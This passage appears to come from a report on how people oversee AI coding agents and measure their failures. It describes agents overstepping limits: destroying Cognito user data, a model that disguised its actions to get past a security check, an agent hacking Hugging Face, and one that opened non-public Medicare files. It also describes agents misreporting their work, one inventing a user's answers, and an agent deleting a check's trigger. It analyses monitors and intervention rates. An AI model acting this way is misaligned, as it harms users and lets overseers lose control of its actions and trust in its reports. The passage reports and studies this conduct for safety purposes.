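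In another case, a security check blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and disclosed this in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the overall outcome. The approver in the earlier invoice file example had the same difficulty, which has far more chances to occur in a run that lasts for days.

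OpenAI paused all internal access to the model. Stopping individual sessions wouldn't have been enough, because the same tendency could have appeared in the next one. OpenAI could pause access easily because it had built the model, was monitoring its use and controlled who could run it. Lemkin could stop using Replit's agent, but only Replit could change it for everyone else.

OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, which should also help with the kind of forgetting that Yue suspected. It gave users a better view of what the agent had done and more control over it. It also added a monitoring system that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user.

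To check the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no rates, and it warns that the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in each replay. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process that the model had permission to stop on the machine. Calling this "low severity" understates what the model attempted, although the command did no harm because it timed out before it ran.

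As of July 20, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access had resumed. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it covers a small group of users over a short period.

The monitor can watch for hours without losing concentration, which is the part of halting an agent that people do worst. It also stops the work before the user has to find the right control. But the user still decides whether to let the agent continue. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If most of the alarms a user sees are false, she may come to dismiss them as readily as other users approve permission prompts.

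## What interventions show about how agents fail

In the billing case, the session log shows that the developer pressed Escape, but only her next message shows that she was objecting to the voucher edits. To learn how agents fail, researchers have to read what people say to them when something goes wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

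Tang and colleagues were looking for episodes of "misalignment", by which they mean breakdowns between a developer and an agent that become visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. The agent has either failed to follow an instruction or failed to do what the developer meant by it. This is a more ordinary meaning than the one AI researchers often have in mind, which is a system pursuing goals nobody intended. The voucher edits would count as an episode, but the rounding error wouldn't, because the developer corrected it by hand without telling the agent.

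### From conversations to episodes

Most of the sessions (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as files, which some developers publish with their code. The other 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60 percent took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may depend on an instruction in the third. It described each breakdown and quoted the messages that supported the description. The researchers inspected 100 of these records and found two common mistakes: the model faulted agents for behaviour that no developer had complained about, and it assumed that agents had skipped work that may have been done but not logged. They then had the model check every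 record against the messages quoted in it, and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records (54 percent).

Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining complaints and judged 93 percent to be genuine. They also rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2. The count is therefore a fairly reliable measure of complaints that have some basis in the conversation.

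The labels on the episodes are less reliable. The model classified each episode by form, cause, severity of damage and how it ended. On 100 episodes that two researchers had also labelled, the model matched their agreed answer 84 percent of the time for form, 72 percent for cause and 64 percent for severity. The researchers had initially agreed with each other on only 65 percent of causes and 71 percent of severities, so a log often doesn't contain enough information to determine either one.

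### Seven forms of failure

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a stated constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
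| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The percentages add up to about 130 because 30 percent of the episodes have more than one label.

Many constraint violations break rules about how the agent should work rather than what it should build. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required. Other violations did real harm. One developer wanted customers to be able to log in without a password, and the agent changed the settings of Amazon Cognito, the service that held the customers' accounts, in a way that destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained, it prepared another change that would have deleted the accounts again. The label "constraint violation" fits the second change better than the first, because Tang and colleagues say the agent should have inferred the constraint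 once the data was gone. Their category, however, is meant for constraints that a developer has stated.

An agent misreads a request when it picks a plausible meaning that the developer didn't have in mind. For example, a developer asked whether a page of popular memes could be paginated. The agent built a page that loads more memes as the reader scrolls, and called this pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

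When agents make false reports, they usually present partly finished or untested work as finished. In one case, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, the database reported a missing column. In 28 percent of false reports, the agent had also violated a constraint, for example by claiming to have met a condition that it hadn't.

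Tang and colleagues give an example of faulty code in which a developer asked an agent for more thorough tests. The agent wrote one that expected a function to return the year 1961, but the function returned 1936 and the test failed. The researchers attribute the failure to the test, but the quoted messages don't show which year was correct, so the test may have exposed a bug in the function.

When an agent misdiagnoses an error, it can send the developer after the wrong problem. In one case, a website failed to build because of warnings in particular files. The agent said those files no longer existed and blamed old settings. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files.

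Overreach often begins when a user asks a question and the agent acts instead of answering. In one episode, a developer preparing a presentation asked why slide 2 was in landscape format, and the agent responded by changing the format of the slides. The developer wanted landscape throughout, so the agent had also misread the question. 39 percent of overreach episodes are also labeled as misreadings.

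Malformed commands are the rarest form of failure. In one case, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that PowerShell, the program running them, didn't accept, and PowerShell reported the error at once. Among episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected themselves without prompting in about a fifth of those involving malformed commands, compared with 3 percent overall. Such quick feedback may explain the difference.

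### Why the agents went wrong

The most common cause, at 36.5 percent of episodes, is "instruction-following failure". The model assigned it when the developer had given a clear instruction and nothing more specific explained why the agent didn't follow it. This label accounts for 74 percent of constraint violations, but it says little more than that the agent didn't follow a rule. The model couldn't determine a cause in another 26.9 percent of episodes, so the agent's failure remains largely unexplained in up to 63 percent of episodes.

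The remaining causes are more useful for preventing future failures. The developer's instruction was ambiguous or incomplete in 15.4 percent of episodes, including the request for pagination. In 11.1 percent, the agent acted before it had learned enough about the project, and in 9.5 percent it chose to do more than the task required. In 4.3 percent, it lost track of something from earlier in the conversation. In 2.4 percent, it followed its habits against the developer's stated preference, for instance by adding checks to a script meant to stay minimal.

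Some problems also recur across sessions in the same project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 52 percent chance of containing another, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. Malformed commands had the strongest tendency to recur. An agent that uses the wrong kind of command on a developer's machine will probably do so again in later sessions unless someone describes the machine somewhere the agent will look.

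### What the failures cost

In 90.5 percent of episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or some trust in the agent. In 8.4 percent, the agent did damage that was easy to fix, usually to the code it was working on. Eleven episodes, or 0.07 percent, did damage that was hard to reverse. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to it. Five of the 11 affected systems outside the project, as the Cognito changes did, and only one was limited to the code the agent was working on.

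The figure of 11 is less reliable than it may appear, because the model was less accurate on severity than on any other label. Tang and colleagues also ran their method with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on 500 sessions and reported that less than 2 percent of the damage was hard to reverse. That upper limit is nearly 30 times as high as 0.07 percent. Serious damage was clearly rare among the episodes, but the exact number is uncertain.

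Tang and colleagues argue that this good record depends on developers catching mistakes, citing the 91.5 percent of visible resolutions that came only after the developer had pushed back. They may be right, but that percentage is poor evidence. An episode enters the data only if a developer objects, so mistakes that an agent repairs before anyone complains are mostly missing. Also, only 9.3 percent of episodes had a visible resolution, and a developer whose problem is fixed tends to move on to the next request without saying so.

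### Editors and the command line

Command-line agents seem worse at obeying constraints and better at writing code, judging by the shares in the table. But a share says what proportion of the complaints were of one kind, and editor users had far more to complain about. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives a rough number of episodes per 1,000 messages:

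constraint violations: 132 × 32.3% ≈ 43 in editors, 51 × 49.5% ≈ 25 on the command line

faulty code: 132 × 22.9% ≈ 30 in editors, 51 × 8.5% ≈ 4 on the command line

So command-line users reported fewer constraint violations per message, even though these made up a larger share of what they reported.

Damage outside the project, by contrast, is more common on the command line, where the same calculation gives about 0.3 episodes per 1,000 messages, compared with 0.2 in editors. The gap is uncertain because the whole dataset contains only 49 such episodes, but it is plausible because command-line agents more often deploy software, alter a project's history and call outside services.

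It is hard to say how much of this is due to the setting. Most command-line sessions used Claude Code, while most editor sessions used Cursor or an agent not named in the log. The command-line sessions also came later on average, when models were better. People who hand over a whole task may notice a broken rule more readily than a bad line of code, because they aren't reading the lines. When Tang and colleagues compared editor and command-line sessions within SpecStory alone, the main differences shrank but kept the same direction, so they are unlikely to come only from combining two sources. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the setting from that of the agent or the task.

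### A falling rate and growing shares

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the trend line for episodes per message fell by about 0.00026 a day, or roughly 12 episodes per 100 messages over the whole period. Part of the fall must come from the growing use of the command line, where the rate is lower. But even if every user had switched from an editor to the command line, that would account for only about 8 of the 12. Better agents are the obvious explanation for the rest, though developers may also have learned to give clearer instructions or stopped objecting to some things.

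Over the same months, constraint violations and false reports became a larger share of the episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach became a smaller one. This shift alone doesn't show that agents are getting more disobedient or less honest, because a category's share can grow while its number of cases falls. Suppose that 1,000 messages once produced 100 episodes, 30 of them constraint violations, and now produce 50 episodes, 20 of them constraint violations. The share has risen from 30 to 40 percent, but the number of violations has fallen by a third. If the overall rate of episodes per message halves, a category's share has to double for its rate to stay the same.

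Constraint violations rose as a share of episodes both in editors and on the command line. But the rise in false reports isn't statistically significant within either setting, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where false reports make up a larger share of episodes.

Tang and colleagues suggest that model developers reward agents for code that passes tests, which is easy to measure, more than for obeying a user's rules or describing their work honestly. That would explain why the code improved faster. But agents may also have more rules to follow than they used to, and so more chances to break one.

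### Correcting an agent before a person does

Complaints reveal only the failures that people mention. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) instead looked for failures in the actions of a coding agent that thousands of the company's developers use in their editor. They then tested whether fixing those failures automatically would spare people from stepping in.

The researchers first studied hundreds of agent runs that developers had marked with a "dislike" button, and derived categories of misbehaviour from them. They then used AI classifiers to look for the same problems in about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary use. The classifiers found at least one problem in 29 percent of these runs. The agent didn't follow instructions in 16 percent, repeatedly misused its tools in 14 percent, made changes nobody had requested in 7 percent and got stuck in a loop in 5 percent.

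The categories behind the 29 percent figure don't include faulty code, so it isn't a full failure rate. The figure could also be too high for the problems it does cover. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80 percent of a classifier's alarms to be correct, so up to one in five could be false.

The Wink system has a second model read the record of an agent's work at regular intervals. If that model spots a problem, Wink inserts advice into the agent's conversation without showing it to the developer. In one case, a developer had told the agent to use a particular code-review tool, but the agent began reading the code itself instead. Wink inserted a reminder of the instruction, and the agent then ran the tool.

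The agent recovered 91 percent of the time when Wink intervened once, and 79 percent of the time in runs where it intervened repeatedly. An AI judge counted the agent as recovered if, over the next 15 steps, it had stopped misbehaving and was making progress. An agent could meet this standard and still finish the task badly. It might also have recovered without any advice, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the advice sometimes arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

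Comparisons with a control group are more informative, and they show smaller effects. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6 percent of its checks when it only monitored agents, and in 15.1 percent when it also gave them advice. In a 15-day trial that split live use in half, engineers intervened 4.2 percent less often per session with Wink than without it.

Wink had a recovery rate of 91 percent, but interventions fell by only 4.2 percent. Part of the gap arose because Wink's advice sometimes led an agent to stop and consult the user. The recovery rate probably also overstates Wink's effectiveness. But most interventions at Meta probably had causes other than the misbehaviour Wink detects, such as faulty code or a developer who wanted something different. Even a company that eliminated loops and misused tools shouldn't expect its staff to be able to stop watching its agents.

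Newer or larger models don't reduce every kind of failure. At Meta, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in 13.2 percent of runs, compared with 18.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus got stuck in loops in 3.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent for Sonnet, and tool failures were about as common with both. Nothing indicates that Meta assigned the models at random, so developers may have given Opus the harder jobs.

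### What projects turn down

A rejected pull request often doesn't show that the agent's work was bad. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests on popular GitHub projects, of which 71 percent were merged. They sampled 600 of the rejected ones and could still open 562. In 228 of these, no person had engaged meaningfully with the work before it was closed. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed tests or builds. A further 24 proposed something the project didn't want, 19 were incorrect and 15 were incomplete.

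Three more studies used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) cover only bug fixes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) includes other work but leaves out pull requests with no human comments. Their detailed reasons are sorted into three groups below.

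| | Rejected pull requests examined | Agent or its code at fault | Other reason | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 31% | 33% |

"Other reason" covers duplicates, low-priority pull requests and, in most of the studies, those that a project closed for inactivity. Ehsani and colleagues separately count neglected pull requests, which appear here under "no reason found".

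The two studies of bug fixes disagree most, even though every pull request available to Abujadallah and colleagues was also in the pool that Alam and colleagues used. Abujadallah's team found no clear reason for rejection in half of its cases, compared with 4 percent for Alam's team. Alam's team followed links to related problem reports and other pull requests, which may have revealed reasons that the discussion alone didn't give. It may also have been more willing to infer a reason. Estimates of how often agents are to blame for a rejection therefore depend a good deal on who reads the record.

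The studies' results are more similar when unexplained rejections are excluded, with agents or their code at fault in 40 to 53 percent of the rest. These figures may be slightly high, since a test can also fail because of a fault in the project's own testing system.

Revisions made before a merge aren't a clear sign of agent failure either, because developers revise human work almost as often. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it. Projects accepted 84 percent of the agent pull requests and 91 percent of the human ones. Developers revised 45 percent of the accepted agent pull requests before merging them, and 41.5 percent of the accepted human ones. Nearly half of the revisions to the agent's work fixed bugs, while others improved documentation,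 structure or style.

Reviewers also pass on knowledge in their comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from humans. Most of the interventions on agents' work gave guidance, such as explaining a project's conventions. The company's rounding rule in the billing case is an example of this kind of knowledge.

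### Which failures appear when

Agents ignore instructions and make unrequested changes at every stage. Developers complain about both problems during sessions, Meta's classifiers found both in the agent's actions, and reviewers find them in finished work. In nine of the pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined, the agent failed to carry out a reviewer's explicit requests, sometimes after several rounds. Faulty code also appears both during sessions and in review. Meta had no category for faulty code, so its results don't show whether the agent produced any.

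Agents' false reports take different forms in the session and in review. During a session, the agent tells the developer that a broken feature works. In a pull request, the agent's description may not match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines this second problem. The reviewer may be easier to mislead than the developer, because she hasn't seen the session and may rely on the description to decide where to look.

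Loops and misused tools show up mainly while the agent is running, because the failed attempts have usually disappeared by the time a reviewer sees the code. Meta's classifiers found tool failures in 14 percent of runs, but malformed commands led to complaints in at most about 2 percent of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. The two categories aren't identical, and Meta's agent has many internal tools it can misuse. Still, developers seem to let most of these errors pass, probably because the agent tries again.

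Some problems become visible only when a reviewer checks the finished work against the rest of the project. A developer may be happy with a fix until a reviewer points out that a colleague has already merged the same one, that the pull request was sent to the wrong branch, or that a required legal agreement is missing. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) analysed 19,450 review comments on agents' pull requests. Apart from correctness, they mostly concerned missing documentation, the need to restructure code, formatting, tests and security.

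However, AI agents write some of the review comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent pull requests with a recorded review, 59 percent had been reviewed only by other agents. Agents also wrote 72 percent of the comments. A list of reviewers' objections may therefore include objections from AI reviewers, unless the researchers removed their comments first.

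### Separating the agent's failures from other people's

Session logs are the best place to look for unclear requests. Tang and colleagues attribute 15 percent of episodes to unclear requests, whereas Abujadallah and colleagues found that the agent had misunderstood the requirements in only two of 306 rejected fixes. Developers may have cleared up most misunderstandings before anyone opened a pull request. Reviewers also rarely see what the developer asked for, so they may be unable to tell a misunderstood request from a badly executed one.

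An unclear request doesn't fully excuse the agent, because it could have asked. One reasonable test is whether a competent colleague with the same access would have found the answer or known to ask. By that test, the scrolling meme page is partly the agent's fault, since "pagination" normally means separate pages.

About 58 percent of the episodes are labeled with a cause on the agent's side, and the rest have either an unclear request or no known cause. The labels are wrong too often to trust the exact figure, but it suggests that somewhat more than half of the complaints developers make during a session reflect a failure by the agent.

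The comparable share for rejected pull requests is 25 to 39 percent, because maintainers close them for many reasons unrelated to quality. If a developer has two agents attempt the same repair and merges the better version, she rejects the other even if it would have worked. When maintainers turn down a sound change because they have other priorities, any mistake was made by the person who gave the agent the task.

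Unwanted work still takes time to review. Abujadallah and colleagues found that fixes closed because they were no longer relevant had already received a median of three comments. To reduce that time, a company needs to choose its agents' tasks more carefully. A better agent would help only if it checked for existing work before starting.

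## What interventions leave out

In the billing case, the developer corrected the agent's rounding by hand. If she had skipped those lines, the session log would have looked the same, but customers would have received wrong bills.

A silent failure is an agent error with no human reaction in the record. Estimating how often agents fail from how often people step in requires knowing how many failures are silent, which can't be determined from the record.

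### One intervention rate, many failure rates

The link between the two rates can be written as

I = f × d × a + (1 − f) × g

The overseer intervenes in a share *I* of turns, and the agent fails in a share *f*. When the agent fails, she notices with probability *d* and, if she notices, acts with probability *a*. When the agent hasn't failed, she intervenes anyway with probability *g*, perhaps because she wants to take the next step herself.

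Suppose that g is zero, and compare two invented teams.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the agent fails | 6% | 35% |
| Failures the overseer catches (d × a) | 80% | 13.6% |
| Turns with an intervention | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Turns with an uncaught failure | 1.2% | 30.2% |

The numbers are illustrative, although 13.6 percent is also the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The two teams intervene equally often, but Team B lets through 25 times as many failures.

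If g isn't zero, the range of possible failure rates is even wider. An agent that never failed would have an intervention rate of 4.8 percent if its overseer stopped it that often for reasons other than failure. If g is known, the intervention rate sets a minimum for the failure rate, because an overseer can at most catch every failure. If g were 2 percent, for example, the agent would have to fail in at least 2.9 percent of turns to produce an intervention rate of 4.8 percent. The intervention rate sets no useful maximum unless somebody also measures how many of the failures the overseer catches.

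A fall in interventions over time may mean that the agent has improved, but it may also mean that the overseer has become less attentive, lost the authority to object or stopped changing her mind. Improvement can itself make the overseer less attentive, since people tend to watch a system less closely once it has become reliable, and interventions would then fall faster than failures.

### How failures drop out of the record

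Some errors go unrecorded because the overseer fixes them without comment. Tang and colleagues warn that counting only the failures a developer objects to undercounts some kinds more than others. A developer usually has to tell the agent that it has broken a rule or done too much, but she may fix a small coding error herself in the editor. If an agent broke rules 100 times and made 100 coding errors, and the developer complained about 80 of the broken rules and 40 of the coding errors, broken rules would appear twice as common. Faulty code may therefore make up a larger share of agents' errors than of the recorded episodes.

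In the 90.7 percent of episodes with no visible resolution, the agent may have fixed the problem, or the developer may have fixed it, put up with it or abandoned the task. Developers said they had taken over the work in 5.5 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution. Tang and colleagues consider this figure an underestimate because developers seldom announce that they are taking over.

Labeling rules can also count silence as success. One published version of the SWE-chat dataset from Baumann and colleagues marks an agent's answer as accepted unless the developer's next message pushes back. This rule counts an answer as accepted even if the developer moved on without testing it or fixed it by hand.

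Ordinary chat logs give some idea of how often AI failures draw no reaction from users. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63 percent of them. Users gave no sign of a problem in 79 percent of these failed conversations and reacted visibly in 12 percent. In the remaining 9 percent, they noticed some problems and missed others.

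ChatGPT sometimes answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and the user didn't object because the answer was plausible. It also sometimes stated something false with complete confidence, and the user accepted it. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without complaining even though the request is unresolved. Walkaways are hard to identify because satisfied users may also leave without saying anything more.

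The 79 percent figure says less about users' attention than it seems to. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log couldn't contain her reaction to the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof say that single-message conversations don't account for most of the invisible failures, but their own percentages imply that they do. If every failure in a single-message conversation is invisible, such conversations must contain 58 percent of all failures to produce the overall figure:

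0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%

They would then supply 58 of every 79 invisible failures, or about 73 percent.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so the test can't show whether people have become better at noticing failures.

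AI models produced all of the labels, and agreement between them doesn't show that either was right. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of the labels for whether and how visibly a conversation had failed, but both worked from the same short report of signals, such as a user's frustration. When they read the conversations instead of the report, they agreed on 86 percent.

Failures may be silent less often when people supervise coding agents. Of the ten most common subjects in the chats, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users who can check the answers and tend to object. But even if overseers reacted to half of all failures and never intervened for any other reason, an intervention rate of 4.8 percent would mean a failure rate of 9.6 percent.

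### When the agent reports success

An overseer is less likely to notice a failure if the agent reports success. The research lab Transluce looked for such reports in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from the work of the lab's own staff. Transluce says an agent is "overselling" if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. The agent must also have had access to accurate information, for example in its tools' output, but it need not have intended to mislead.

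A Claude model compared what each agent told its user with what its tools had returned, which can reveal false reports even if the user never objected to them. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about her plans and save her decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent invented the answers, recorded them as the user's decisions and presented her with a summary. She noticed only because she read the summary and couldn't remember being asked the questions.

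Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86 sessions. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live, but honest mistakes didn't count. To avoid false alarms, the lab told the model judging the sessions to treat doubtful cases as not severe. It also found that omissions were hard to detect, because the model had to check the whole session to confirm that something was missing. The 1.8 percent is therefore more likely too low than too high for severe cases, and it doesn't include milder ones.

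In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate was only 0.1 percent. The two groups of sessions probably differed in their users, tasks and models, so a company can't assume either figure applies to its own agents.

Agents can also weaken the checks that would have exposed an error. Transluce found severe cases of this in 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions. In one case, an automatic check stopped an agent from making changes itself, and the agent deleted the check's trigger. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit review rules that the agent could break. Many other sessions had no such rules, so the rate across all sessions understates how often agents evade a check when there is one.

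### Failures that come to light later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, so in a count of interventions taken in July, the incident would have looked the same as a run in which nothing went wrong.

OpenAI was also slow to notice when one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, unnamed people familiar with the investigation said the intrusion lasted for days and OpenAI noticed only well after it was over, when the FBI already knew. If they are right, OpenAI could have shut the agent down but didn't know it needed to.

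### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. The company concludes that employees were giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results while "needing to intervene less often".

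By itself, the 39 percent fall in interventions would be weak evidence of what employees needed to do. They may have stopped watching, or their sessions may have become shorter. If the average session had 60 turns in August and 30 in December, the rate per turn would have risen from 9 to 11 percent, even though interventions per session fell.

The success rate doubled, which makes the favourable interpretation more credible, provided that this measure could detect the errors employees missed. If employees had merely become careless, more errors would have survived and the success rate should have fallen or stayed the same.

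That condition may not hold, because Claude judged how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say what evidence these judgments needed, though its later study of expertise required verifiable evidence of success. If Claude treated a lack of complaints as a sign of success, an employee who stopped objecting would have both lowered the intervention count and raised the success rate.

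Anthropic also doesn't publish the success rates, which affect how much of the drop in interventions the doubling in success could explain. If interventions are proportional to the share of tasks that fail, a rise in success from 28 to 56 percent would account for the whole drop, because failures would fall from 72 to 44 percent. A rise from 10 to 20 percent would also double the success rate, but it would reduce failures by only 11 percent, from 90 to 80 percent, so most of the drop would need another explanation. This comparison is rough because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count covers all sessions.

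A better agent is still the most likely explanation for at least part of the change. Employees may also have learned to give clearer instructions or choose more suitable tasks. But the figures don't include how many errors employees missed in either August or December, so they can't establish that it was safe to step in less.

### Measuring what overseers miss

A company can measure d × a directly by planting errors in an agent's work, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors. Suppose overseers catch 30 out of 100. Given sampling error alone, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 39 percent. With an intervention rate of 4.8 percent and g at zero, the agent's failure rate could then be anywhere from about 12 to 23 percent.

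The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the agent makes. Someone who notices a command to delete a database may still miss a rounding error, so the catch rate for such commands is a poor guide to the catch rate for rounding errors. Overseers who know that their employer plants errors may look harder, which is good for customers but inflates the estimate. Someone has to track every planted error and remove those that overseers miss. Anthropic avoided this in its test by changing only the text of a permission prompt, but a company can't test how well people review finished code that way.

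A second expert could also review a random sample of the work that the first overseer accepted. In the example of the two invented teams, about one of every 100 turns that passed without an intervention would contain a failure in Team A, compared with about 32 in Team B. Even a fairly small sample would reveal this difference, which the intervention rate does not show.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model than today's, on a set of software tasks. The agent passed the project maintainers' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points, but when METR reviewed some of its pull requests by hand, none were ready to merge as they stood. These were test tasks rather than work that an overseer had accepted, but a company that relied on automated tests could likewise accept work that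 wasn't ready to merge.

Second reviews take experts' time, and the experts may disagree about what counts as a failure. It helps to hide the first overseer's decision from them, since they might otherwise defer to it. They can also miss the same things the first overseer missed. In the billing case, a second reviewer who didn't know about yearly customers wouldn't have noticed that the test for those customers was missing.

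Records of later defects can reveal problems that no reviewer foresaw. Companies already keep bug reports, customer complaints and lists of changes they had to reverse, so collecting the data takes little effort. The drawback is delay, as OpenAI would have needed about two months of records to catch the Medicare incident. Recent work also tends to look better than older work because its faults have had less time to emerge, so a company has to follow each month's work for the same length of time before comparing one month with another.

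A defect is recorded as the agent's only if somebody notices it and traces it to the agent. Customers who lose a cent to a rounding error may never complain, while a trivial fault on a busy page may produce dozens of reports. Defect records are therefore more useful for finding serious failures than for estimating the total number of defects.

### Replaying the work

None of these methods shows whether an intervention improved the outcome. When the developer told the agent to remove its voucher edits, the agent might have been about to remove them anyway. To find out, a researcher could restore the project to the moment before her message, let the agent continue several times with the message and several times without it, and compare the average results. The repeated runs are necessary because agents don't do exactly the same thing each time.

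*From Tasks to Turns* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method. The researchers save the state of a task before a person gives an instruction and again after the agent has acted on that instruction. From each checkpoint, an agent finishes the task without further help. Both runs use the same model, budget and stopping rules. The researchers compare the quality of the two results and the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process, that each run needed to finish.

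They applied this to 85 sessions in which real people worked with AI on code or text. Tests or criteria fixed in advance determined whether each result was acceptable. Of 600 checkpoint pairs, 506 had valid results.

| Result from the later checkpoint | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality | 49 | 9.7% |
| Same quality | 409 | 80.8% |
| Worse quality | 48 | 9.5% |

Improvements and declines were almost equally common, so these results provide no evidence that the human turns improved quality on average. They also don't show that the turns were useless, because many of the instructions may not have been corrections and a pass/fail test can't detect a small improvement. A user who asks for clearer code may get it without changing the test result.

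When the quality was the same, the amount of work left often differed. From the later checkpoint, 27 percent of the runs used more than 20 percent fewer tokens to finish, and 31 percent used more than 20 percent more. Wang and colleagues argue that the final result does not show differences in how much computation a task still needs.

Much of that variation could be chance. In a separate code-repair experiment, the researchers ran the agent three times from the same checkpoint. In 90 percent of the pairs of runs, one run used up to about three times as many tokens as the other. A 20 percent difference between two checkpoints is small by comparison, and the researchers say that 20 percent isn't a test of statistical significance for any single pair.

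The method also doesn't isolate the human contribution, because the later checkpoint includes the agent's work after the instruction, some of which it might have done anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't the causal effects of individual instructions. Measuring those effects would require two continuations from the same checkpoint, one with the instruction and one without, which they leave to future research.

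One study compared different kinds of guidance, but with AI models playing the human. On a set of only 15 multi-step command-line tasks, the success rate was 81 percent with expert-style guidance and 71 percent with guidance in the style of an ordinary user. On the code-repair tasks, ordinary guidance reached 100 percent and expert guidance 98.6 percent, so there was almost no room for expertise to help. Guidance also roughly doubled token use on code repair, from about 16,800 tokens per task for an agent working alone to about 34,200 for the agent and its simulated guide together.

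Replays work only if a researcher can restore the original conditions. A researcher can restore a folder of code, but can't undo a refund or make a customer forget an earlier reply. Simulating the payment service or the customer would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

It would be much cheaper to have a model read the original session and judge whether the person's instruction had helped. Wang and colleagues tested four such methods on sessions with simulated or archived guidance. In the command-line tasks, the best method predicted the result correctly 64 percent of the time. Always answering "no change" would have been right 82 percent of the time, because quality was the same from both checkpoints in that share of comparisons. All four methods did worse than always answering "no change" in all four groups of tasks. Companies can't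 yet rely on a model's reading of the log to judge whether their overseers' instructions improve the work.

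## How representative the studied overseers are

A sample of overseers can represent one population well and another badly. The relevant population could be everyone who uses an agent, everyone whose job includes overseeing one, all deployments, or all actions that agents take.

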